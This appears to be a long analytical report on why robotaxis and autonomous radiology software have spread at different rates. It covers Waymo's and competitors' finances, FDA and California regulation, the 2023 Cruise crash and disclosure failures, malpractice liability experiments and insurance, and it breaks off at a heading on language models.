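Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, to pay for launches in over 20 more cities, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Alphabet reportedly supplied $13 billion of it. In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing.

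Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it in a division called Other Bets, which also contains an internet service and several smaller businesses. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The $21 billion that Waymo raised and borrowed would cover about two and a half years of losses at that rate, even if Waymo were responsible for all of them.

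Half a million rides a week at $19.69 would bring in about $128 million a quarter, roughly a third of the division's revenue. In February, when Waymo was giving fewer rides, the investment-research firm Sacra estimated $355 million a year, or about $89 million a quarter. Both figures are far smaller than the division's loss.

That doesn't prove that Waymo loses money on each ride. Much of the spending probably goes on engineers who improve the software, and that cost need not double when rides double. Spending on depots, cleaning and electricity does grow with the service. Without Waymo's own accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of the loss comes from each kind of spending, which largely determines whether growth will make the company profitable.

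The division's revenue rose by only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides rose by about half. Falling fares could be part of the reason, though other businesses in the division may have shrunk. According to RideWise, Waymo charged 30% to 40% more than Uber in mid-2025 but only 12.7% more in early 2026. Cheaper rides attract more passengers but leave less money to pay for the empty miles.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

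Tesla is trying to make robotaxis cheaper by using simpler equipment. Waymo's newest car, the Ojai, has 13 cameras as well as radar and lidar, whereas Tesla relies on cameras and considers lidar an unnecessary expense. Tesla's software therefore has to use camera images to estimate distances that lidar would measure directly. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, went on sale in November 2026 for $29,990, plus a monthly charge for the driving software.

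When Tesla began driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April, observers had spotted only two cars in each city, and the Houston service area was about 25 square miles, according to EVwire. By late October, the Houston area had grown to about 250 square miles. In November, Tesla's Austin service area reached about 440 square miles, nearly three times the size of Waymo's there in September. Also in November, Tesla overtook Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas, with 1,302 to Waymo's 1,297. A week later, Tesla registered 200 more Cybercabs at once.

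Those figures are a better measure of Tesla's ambition than of how much people use its service. A registered car may be parked and unused, and a large service area with few cars means long waits. One tracker found that Tesla picked passengers up at the door in only 69% of the area it advertised. Still, Tesla went quickly from a handful of cars to more than a thousand registrations, in seven months, and did so without Waymo's long history of driverless miles.

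Amazon's Zoox designed its own passenger pod instead of adding sensors to an existing car. The pod carries passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and people in Las Vegas have been able to book it through Uber since November. In Atlanta, only Zoox employees can ride so far. Zoox is years behind Waymo in the number of cities it serves.

In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis by November 2026, and its robotaxi revenue for the third quarter was $17.8 million, up 165% from a year earlier. That is about $70 a day for each car, compared with roughly $350 for Waymo, which has about 4,000 cars and provides half a million rides a week. Pony.ai's figure is lower partly because taxi fares in China are far lower, and probably also because many of its cars had joined the fleet too recently to earn much. With such low fares, a Chinese operator has to run its cars much more cheaply than Waymo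 to make a profit.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo was providing that April. WeRide, another Chinese company, began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The market is growing as fast as Pony.ai's revenue, so both have probably expanded a good deal since then.

### Cost per city, or cost per ride?

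The cost of opening cities doesn't seem to be limiting Waymo. Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots for its robotaxi partners in three cities, or about $33 million per city. At that price, depots in 20 cities would cost less than $700 million, a small part of what Waymo raised in 2026. Mapping and testing take about a year, but Waymo can do them in many cities at once.

Expanding the fleet in those cities is harder. Software improvements can reach every car in days, but every extra thousand rides requires more vehicles, chargers and cleaners. This would explain why the number of cities has risen fivefold since the start of 2025 while weekly rides have risen perhaps threefold, and why California still accounts for more than half of all rides. John Casesa, a banker who specialises in the car industry, told Axios that investors want to see a profitable business before they pay for depots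 on a large scale.

Demand is harder to judge. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with Waymo taking passengers from human drivers, though other things could have reduced their work. But the growth in empty miles suggests that Waymo had more cars than it could fill in California, at least for a few months.

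So far, robotaxis look more like a new airline than a new app, growing steadily as Waymo buys vehicles and builds places to keep them. At its 2025 pace, Waymo would reach a million rides a week around January 2028. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that JPMorgan analysts expect the company to have 7% of the American ride-hailing market by 2030, and think this estimate might be too low.

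Cheaper cars are the most likely way to speed up growth. Waymo expects Hyundai vehicles to join its fleet from December, and a Tesla Cybercab at $30,000 could make driverless rides profitable in places where Waymo's cars would lose money. But Waymo achieved its safety record with cars that use lidar and detailed maps, so Tesla will have to show through its own driving record that a cheaper car can be as safe.

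## What regulators allowed and what they stopped

Regulation only partly explains why these technologies spread slowly. Companies usually need a government's permission to sell software that reads scans or to run cars without drivers, and many people blame this for the delay. Rules have stopped some uses, such as having software report X-rays in Britain without a doctor. But Watson for Oncology needed no permission in the United States, and hundreds of radiology programs received it years ago.

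### The American routes for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses scans as a medical device and regulates it according to risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices count as moderate risk. Their makers normally file a 510(k), an application to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, a company can ask the FDA to create a new category through a de novo request. High-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of 1,430 AI devices, of which 1,376 came through the 510(k) route.

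The FDA also distinguishes between assistive tools, which help a physician who still reads the scan and signs the report, and autonomous tools, which work without a physician. An assistive tool has to match products already on sale. According to Mousa, the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject images it can't handle, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

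*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's list contained more than 1,600 AI devices in September 2026. About three quarters of them are for radiology. IntuitionLabs counts 226 authorisations in 2023 and 335 in 2025, so the FDA's authorisation process has not kept assistive software off the market.

Permission to sell a device is weak evidence that it helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every device on the list of cleared devices in December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

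### The conditions on IDx-DR

The best-known autonomous program is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs each eye twice, and the program reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, without a doctor having to look at the pictures.

According to the FDA's decision summary, as copied in *IDx-DR* by the consultancy Innolitics, the program is only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic must use a Topcon NW400 camera. If the photographs are too poor, the program gives no result, and the clinic must repeat the test or refer the patient to an eye specialist. The program does not look for glaucoma or any other eye disease.

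The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed pictures with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the program's results. The program had to reach 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. It detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5%).

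The program only narrowly met its sensitivity target. Another 35 patients had no complete expert grading, and if all of them had been ill, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target. But the program found every patient in the trial whose retinopathy was past a moderate stage. The FDA also reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so a later test would probably catch a case that the first one missed, though this reasoning wouldn't apply to a blood clot in the lungs.

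This was a much better test than most radiology software has had, because ordinary staff used the program on the kind of patients it was meant for. The FDA reviewed it quickly, granting the company's request of 12 January 2018 on 11 April. Other de novo decisions can take more than a year, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. But IDx-DR created a category, so later programs of the same kind could use the easier 510(k) route.

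Regulation is less of an obstacle to retraining a model than it was. Mousa writes that a company has to seek new approval each time, but since 2022 the law has let companies describe planned changes in their first application and then make those changes without filing again.

### Why Watson needed no clearance

Watson for Oncology used patient details that a nurse typed in and gave its advice to a doctor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says such software is not a medical device if it lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. IBM had lobbied for an exclusion of this kind. The company was selling Watson before the law passed and never needed FDA clearance.

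Watson might not have met the condition about independent review if anyone had checked, because its advice did not come from the articles it attached. But nobody stopped IBM from selling it, so regulation can't explain why Watson failed. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would have delayed Watson, but it might also have shown hospitals how little the product offered them.

### The FDA's decisions in 2026

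Some companies say American rules hold back better radiology software. Harrison.ai, which makes such software, backed a petition to exempt four types of it from the FDA's 510(k) review when the maker already had a clearance for a similar product. According to the petition, described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, manufacturers often seek American clearance for only a few of their products' functions because the process is more burdensome than Europe's. If so, the rules are partly why the programs in American hospitals are narrow.

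On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had examined several years of successful applications in one category of detection software. It had put every one on hold at some point, always partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had obtained a clearance before. This is good evidence that the review finds real faults, although it doesn't show how many of them would have harmed patients.

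The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a program got worse. The FDA answered that, without a biopsy, a doctor often can't tell whether the software's mark on a mammogram is right. The experiments on automation bias support the agency, because readers missed more cancers when the software had missed them too. RSNA, a radiologists' society, added that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

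The FDA has been less strict about software that works with text. Under guidance it updated in 2026, a program that summarises findings a radiologist has already written may avoid review, but the researcher Bill Lotter says in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that software analysing the image itself is still a medical device.

This distinction matters most for AI that drafts a whole report from a scan, which seems to save radiologists more time than software that marks suspicious spots. According to Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, the FDA had authorised no such product by June 2026, and American practices could use one only in approved research studies. If rules are delaying any useful radiology software now, it is probably this kind.

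Programs that draft radiology reports are hard for the FDA to evaluate. A conventional program answers one question, so its maker can measure how often the answer is right, but a drafted report may contain any of thousands of findings, each with a location and a severity. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, found them weak at measuring and locating abnormalities, and says they still sometimes report ones that don't exist.

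The FDA has given Cognita and its competitor Aidoc a "breakthrough" designation, which brings regular contact with the agency and faster review. Harrison.ai received one in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In August the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

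### Reporting a scan without a doctor

Even when regulators clear an AI to read scans on its own, other rules may still require a doctor. In the United States, Medicare requires a physician to make the final reading, which removes most of the financial reason to try autonomous reading. Two radiologists' societies also urged the FDA to wait, in a letter described in AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Their members have jobs to protect, but they also know what can go wrong.

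British law is stricter. Its radiation rules require a human to sign the report on every X-ray, which makes autonomous reporting illegal, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that sells such software, has suggested that this barrier is "a misunderstanding, or a mirage", because a hospital can still have someone sign. But if a doctor signed without looking at the X-ray, that would meet the rule's wording but not its purpose, and if the doctor did look, the software would save little time.

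Elsewhere in Europe, companies need a CE mark, a certificate that a product meets European requirements. In 2022 Oxipit's program ChestLink became the first to get one for reporting chest X-rays on its own. It writes a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Normal X-rays are an attractive target because they are so common. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites studies in which only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays showed disease.

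Oxipit (2022) describes a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, the program would report about 328 of the 900 normal ones on its own and leave radiologists the other 672 X-rays to read. Out of every 5,000 X-rays, it would wrongly clear one that was abnormal. In other studies that Nash and colleagues cite, programs set to a sensitivity above 99% had specificities between 28% and 67%. Even where the law allows autonomous reporting, radiologists have to read a large share of the normal X-rays.

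On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a similar certificate for mammograms. Vara's software may now report an examination as clearly normal without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). A second program monitors results at each site and can return all the work to radiologists if the results drift outside set limits. Radiologists used Vara's software in the German PRAIM study, but the study is only indirect evidence for this use because they remained responsible for every mammogram.

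This kind of monitoring is essential once no doctor reads the scans. Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing one radiologist's opinion with another's, but with an autonomous program there are no radiologists' opinions to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the program has cleared. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

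### Permits for driverless cars

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV, which imposed the 2026 freeway ban, decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

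California cities cannot veto driverless ride services. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted three to one to let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, even though city officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of firefighters.

Texas has allowed cars without drivers since 2017 and bars its cities from adding their own rules. For years a company needed little more than insurance, a recording device and a car that could obey traffic laws. A 2025 law requires commercial services to get state authorisation, but companies obtain it largely by certifying that they meet the conditions. The difference between Texas's rules and California's helps explain why Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but uses human supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area. As of early 2026, Tesla had not applied for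 California's driverless permits.

Other places did not allow driverless service. In early 2026 New York still required a person at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis operate outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature. Washington, D.C., where Waymo had announced a service, then also required a person in the car.

No federal agency approves driving software in advance. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet national safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and demand recalls afterwards. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. In late 2026 it was still using these powers to oversee Waymo, while California decided whether the company's cars could use its freeways.

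Federal standards have been a bigger obstacle for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because many were written for cars that have them. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. General Motors applied in 2022 for an exemption for its driverless shuttle, the Origin. It was still waiting for an answer in 2024, and then stopped work on the shuttle, citing regulatory uncertainty. Zoox obtained an exemption in 2025, but only for demonstrations, so its first passengers in Las Vegas rode free.

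### The Cruise crash and what regulators were not told

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, and dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

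Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, which is presumably why Cruise had programmed its cars to do it. A human driver would very probably have understood that someone was under the car. The next month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to a crash.

Cruise met state and federal officials the day after the crash, when many of its employees already knew about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, its staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. A poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its first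 written reports to NHTSA.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including Texas and Arizona, where no regulator had ordered it to.

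Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

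The suspension hurt Cruise badly, but it is weak evidence that regulators stopped a technology that worked. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every two and a half to five miles. Waymo's cars needed help about once every 206 miles in California in 2026, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Waymo operated in San Francisco under the same two agencies, kept its permits and continued to grow. A company that had told regulators everything on the first day might well have returned to the road within months.

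### Delay and danger

Even in states with light rules, robotaxis took years to arrive, and for most of that time the companies were not ready. Arizona required almost no advance approval, but Waymo tested cars there with no one at the wheel for three years before it opened its service to the public. In Texas, no company sold driverless rides until Cruise began in Austin at the end of 2022, five years after the state allowed them.

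California regulators probably delayed self-driving cars by months. The CPUC postponed its 2023 vote from June to August, and in early 2024 it briefly suspended Waymo's request to expand to Los Angeles before granting it on 1 March. The delay in New York has no end date, and Waymo's safety record now makes it much harder to blame the technology.

Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Kalra and a RAND colleague, David Groves, argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would cause many more deaths than allowing cars slightly safer than human drivers. Kalra had earlier worked with another RAND researcher to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Waymo's published crash rates allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. If a robotaxi service drove 21 million miles in a year, human drivers would have about 65 more injury crashes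 over the same distance, including about four with a serious injury or death.

That figure is too high if the cars drive half their miles empty and replace only 10.5 million miles of human driving. They would then prevent about 25 injury crashes, so delaying a service of that size by a year would still do substantial harm. But nobody could have done this calculation in 2017, when there was almost no driverless mileage to base it on, and a regulator who had opened every city to every company then would also have admitted Cruise.

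The argument for strict rules is that they catch dangers that don't yet show up in the statistics. The October 2023 crash was a single event, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed that Cruise's cars might drive off with someone underneath. California banned Waymo from freeways in 2026 before anyone was hurt. The regulators' responses in both cases were narrow or reversible, addressed a known fault, and had far smaller drawbacks than barring every driverless car from a state.

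Medical regulation has done little to slow software that assists radiologists. It has had more effect on software that reads scans on its own, but until recently few programs were good enough for that to matter. Britain's restrictions are now the hardest to defend. Nash and colleagues estimate that 330,000 X-rays there wait more than 30 days for a report, while the law forbids hospitals to let software clear even the most obviously normal ones on its own.

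## Who is liable and who pays

Even where regulators let software work without a person, somebody has to pay when it causes harm. A robotaxi has no driver to sue, so injured people claim against the company that operates it. In a hospital, the radiologist who signed the report is normally liable for errors in it, whatever the software suggested. Robotaxi companies therefore have more reason than hospitals to remove the human, but this explains only part of the difference between them.

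### The radiologist's signature

Patients who sue a doctor for malpractice have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to do what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, and injured them as a result. Radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*.

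A claim against the software's maker is instead a product liability case, in which the patient has to show that the product was defective. That can be hard, because a program that misses one cancer in ten may be performing as its maker promised. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, suggests dividing responsibility by how independently the software works. The developer would be liable for an autonomous tool that a clinic used correctly, and the doctor for an assistive one, because the doctor could have judged the scan without it. Most radiology software is assistive, and Seth notes that vendors disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis.

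Liability could also push doctors towards AI. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that if using accurate software becomes normal practice, a court might find a doctor negligent for not using it.

Radiologists are sued less often than their reputation suggests. AuntMinnie's *NEJM* describes an older study in which 7.2% of radiologists faced a malpractice claim each year, compared with 7.4% of all physicians. About 78% of claims against physicians led to no payment. Still, at 7.2% a year, a radiologist would face about two claims in a 30-year career.

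### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used invented cases to find out how juries might treat AI. In a 2025 experiment, 652 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

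| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged radiologists most harshly for overruling an AI that was right. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed this penalty in the brain case but helped much less in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often think AI "gets everything perfect". A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to tell the jury how often the program raises false alarms. In screening, where disease is rare, far more than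 half of a program's alarms may be false.

In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the warning. The others were told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 people told about a single reading sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 told about two.

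In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both studies, described the resulting incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually causes only an unnecessary test, which the patient undergoes and somebody else pays for. Agreeing with an all-clear also looks legally safe, especially if jurors hear that the program's all-clears are seldom wrong. But readers in the mammography experiments missed the most cancers when the software had marked nothing, so the legally safer choice can put the patient at greater risk.

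Reading every scan twice would reduce the legal risk but take more time. It would also be awkward to combine with software that drafts reports, because a radiologist who starts from an AI draft sees the AI's opinion before forming their own, as in the single-reading case that jurors judged more harshly.

Doctors who follow AI advice seem to run little extra risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

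The Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. For an unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. The AI's support therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points whichever dose the patient received. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the German physicians also thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it.

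The effects are modest, and all the experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides and discuss the case with each other. But the results contradict some legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI.

### Insurance for reports that no doctor reads

Malpractice insurers generally cover doctors who use AI but are wary of AI that works alone. Mousa writes that standard contracts now often limit coverage to interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". Under its *New position* (2025), Medical Protection will help its member doctors with cases involving AI if a clinician kept oversight and made the final decision, but not with cases involving fully autonomous systems or software defects.

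Not every insurer has such a rule. An executive at The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. That promise doesn't settle what happens when no physician was involved. AI exclusions are also appearing in general business insurance, but in July 2026 it was too early to tell how many insurers would adopt them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

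Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 radiologists, each with a 7.2% chance of a claim in a year. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 72 claims a year, and between 56 and 88 in most years. If one program replaces all 1,000 radiologists, the average number of claims could be lower, but a single bad update could produce hundreds in one year. The insurer would have to hold much more money in reserve or refuse to cover the program.

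### Makers that accept the risk

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, found a way around this problem. Its program checks diabetic patients' eyes without a doctor, and the company advertises that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". According to Mousa, the company carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the program's misclassifications. The promise applies only if the clinic followed the FDA's conditions for using the program.

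The company can probably afford this promise because IDx-DR looks for only one, slowly progressing disease. A company that made the same promise for a program reading emergency CT scans would be liable for many more kinds of error, some of which could kill a patient within hours.

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a state-approved programme in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. After that, the AI works independently and the company checks a random 10% of cases, according to Fortune (2026). Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI, so at least one insurer will cover autonomous medical software for a narrow and fairly safe task.

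The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company would have to pay for a mistake, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

The driver of a partly automated car, like a radiologist using assistive software, is supposed to supervise the machine and usually takes the blame if it fails. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami also held the manufacturer, Tesla, responsible for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and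 severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reported.

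The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in July.

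The verdict shows that a warning to pay attention may not protect a company if a jury thinks its product or advertising encouraged people to relax, though one verdict doesn't establish a general rule, particularly while it is under appeal. The plaintiffs used Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot as evidence. A patient's lawyers could try a similar argument against a company whose marketing encouraged radiologists to check its software less carefully.

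### Insurance claims against Waymo

A robotaxi company has no driver to share the blame with, so its costs depend heavily on how often its cars cause crashes. Most injury claims cost far less than the Florida verdict, but a single award of that size would equal nearly six months of Waymo's fares, at half a million rides a week and $19.69 a ride.

In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Staff of Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, wrote the study. They found 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers of recent models and, according to Waymo (2024), 86% fewer claims for property damage.

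Liability claims are a better guide to fault than Waymo's published crash rates, because an insurer pays only when its customer is at least partly responsible. Other drivers often rear-end Waymo's cars, so it makes sense that the company's advantage is larger in claims than in crashes.

A weakness of the study, as of much of the safety evidence, is that Waymo helped produce it. Injury claims can also take years to settle. But the IIHS study, which Waymo did not write, found a similarly large reduction in injury crashes, so the low number of claims is believable.

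### Paying for software that reads scans

In 2001, Medicare began paying American radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with computer-aided detection (CAD), before anyone knew whether the software helped patients. A practice that read 10,000 mammograms a year this way could earn an extra $70,000, whether or not the software found more cancers. Medicare kept paying extra until 2018, long after large studies had found little or no benefit.

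The fee probably wasn't the only reason CAD spread, because early tests had looked promising and radiologists were afraid of missing cancers. But Medicare paid for use instead of results, so practices had little financial reason to check whether the software worked. IBM's customers, by contrast, had to pay for Watson for Oncology themselves, and several dropped it within a few years.

Today hospitals receive no separate fee for using most assistive software. They have to recover its cost by reading more scans in the same time or by spending less on staff, and so far many programs have saved little time.

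IDx-DR is an exception. Digital Diagnostics' *Closing the Care Gap* (2025) tells clinics they can bill for the test under its own code in the American payment system. An ordinary clinic would otherwise have to send the patient to an eye specialist, so the program brings in new revenue. By contrast, a hospital that removed the radiologist from reading scans would save the cost of the reading but lose Medicare's payment for it.

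### Does divided responsibility explain the difference?

Waymo can weigh the savings from removing a driver against the risks, because it bears both. In an American hospital, several parties share them.

| | Waymo robotaxi | Scan in an American hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the software? | Waymo | An outside company |
| Who receives the payment? | Waymo | The hospital and the radiologist |
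| Who saves if no human is needed? | Waymo | The hospital or the radiology practice |
| Who usually pays for a mistake? | Waymo and its insurers | The radiologist's malpractice insurer |

If Oxipit's chest X-ray program were as accurate as the company reported, it would clear about 1,640 of every 5,000 X-rays on its own and wrongly clear one abnormal X-ray. At $10 per reading, the price that Agarwal and colleagues assumed, that would save roughly $16,400 for each missed case. If one missed case in 50 led to a payout, the savings would cover an average payout of up to about $820,000, before counting the cost of the software or the mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway.

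A company might well agree to pay for the software's errors if it also received the savings. In a hospital, the software company has little reason to accept liability unless it gets part of the savings, and the radiologist's insurer has no reason to cover a report that the radiologist never saw.

But a company can control every part of a driverless car service and still not succeed. General Motors owned Cruise, which controlled its own cars and software, yet GM gave up on robotaxis. Divided responsibility doesn't have to stop autonomous medical software either. The makers of IDx-DR and Doctronic found insurance and took on some of the risk themselves, and other companies could do the same if their programs were accurate enough and hospitals paid them to take on the risk.

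A bigger difference between self-driving cars and radiology is the cost of keeping a human involved. A robotaxi with an employee at the wheel costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so Waymo needs to remove the driver to have a viable business. Software that helps a radiologist can be worth buying even if the radiologist stays. Developers have therefore been able to sell such software for years without solving the harder problem of reading scans without a radiologist.

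British hospitals can't legally let software report an X-ray on its own, however the parties divide the risk. When Mitchell Katz said that New York's public hospitals were ready to replace many radiologists, he named regulation, not liability, as the obstacle. If the rules about who may read a scan change, liability will matter more, especially for programs like RADAR that check for more than a hundred conditions at once, because their makers would have to insure against far more kinds of mistake than the maker of IDx-DR does.

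## The argument over applying these cases to language models

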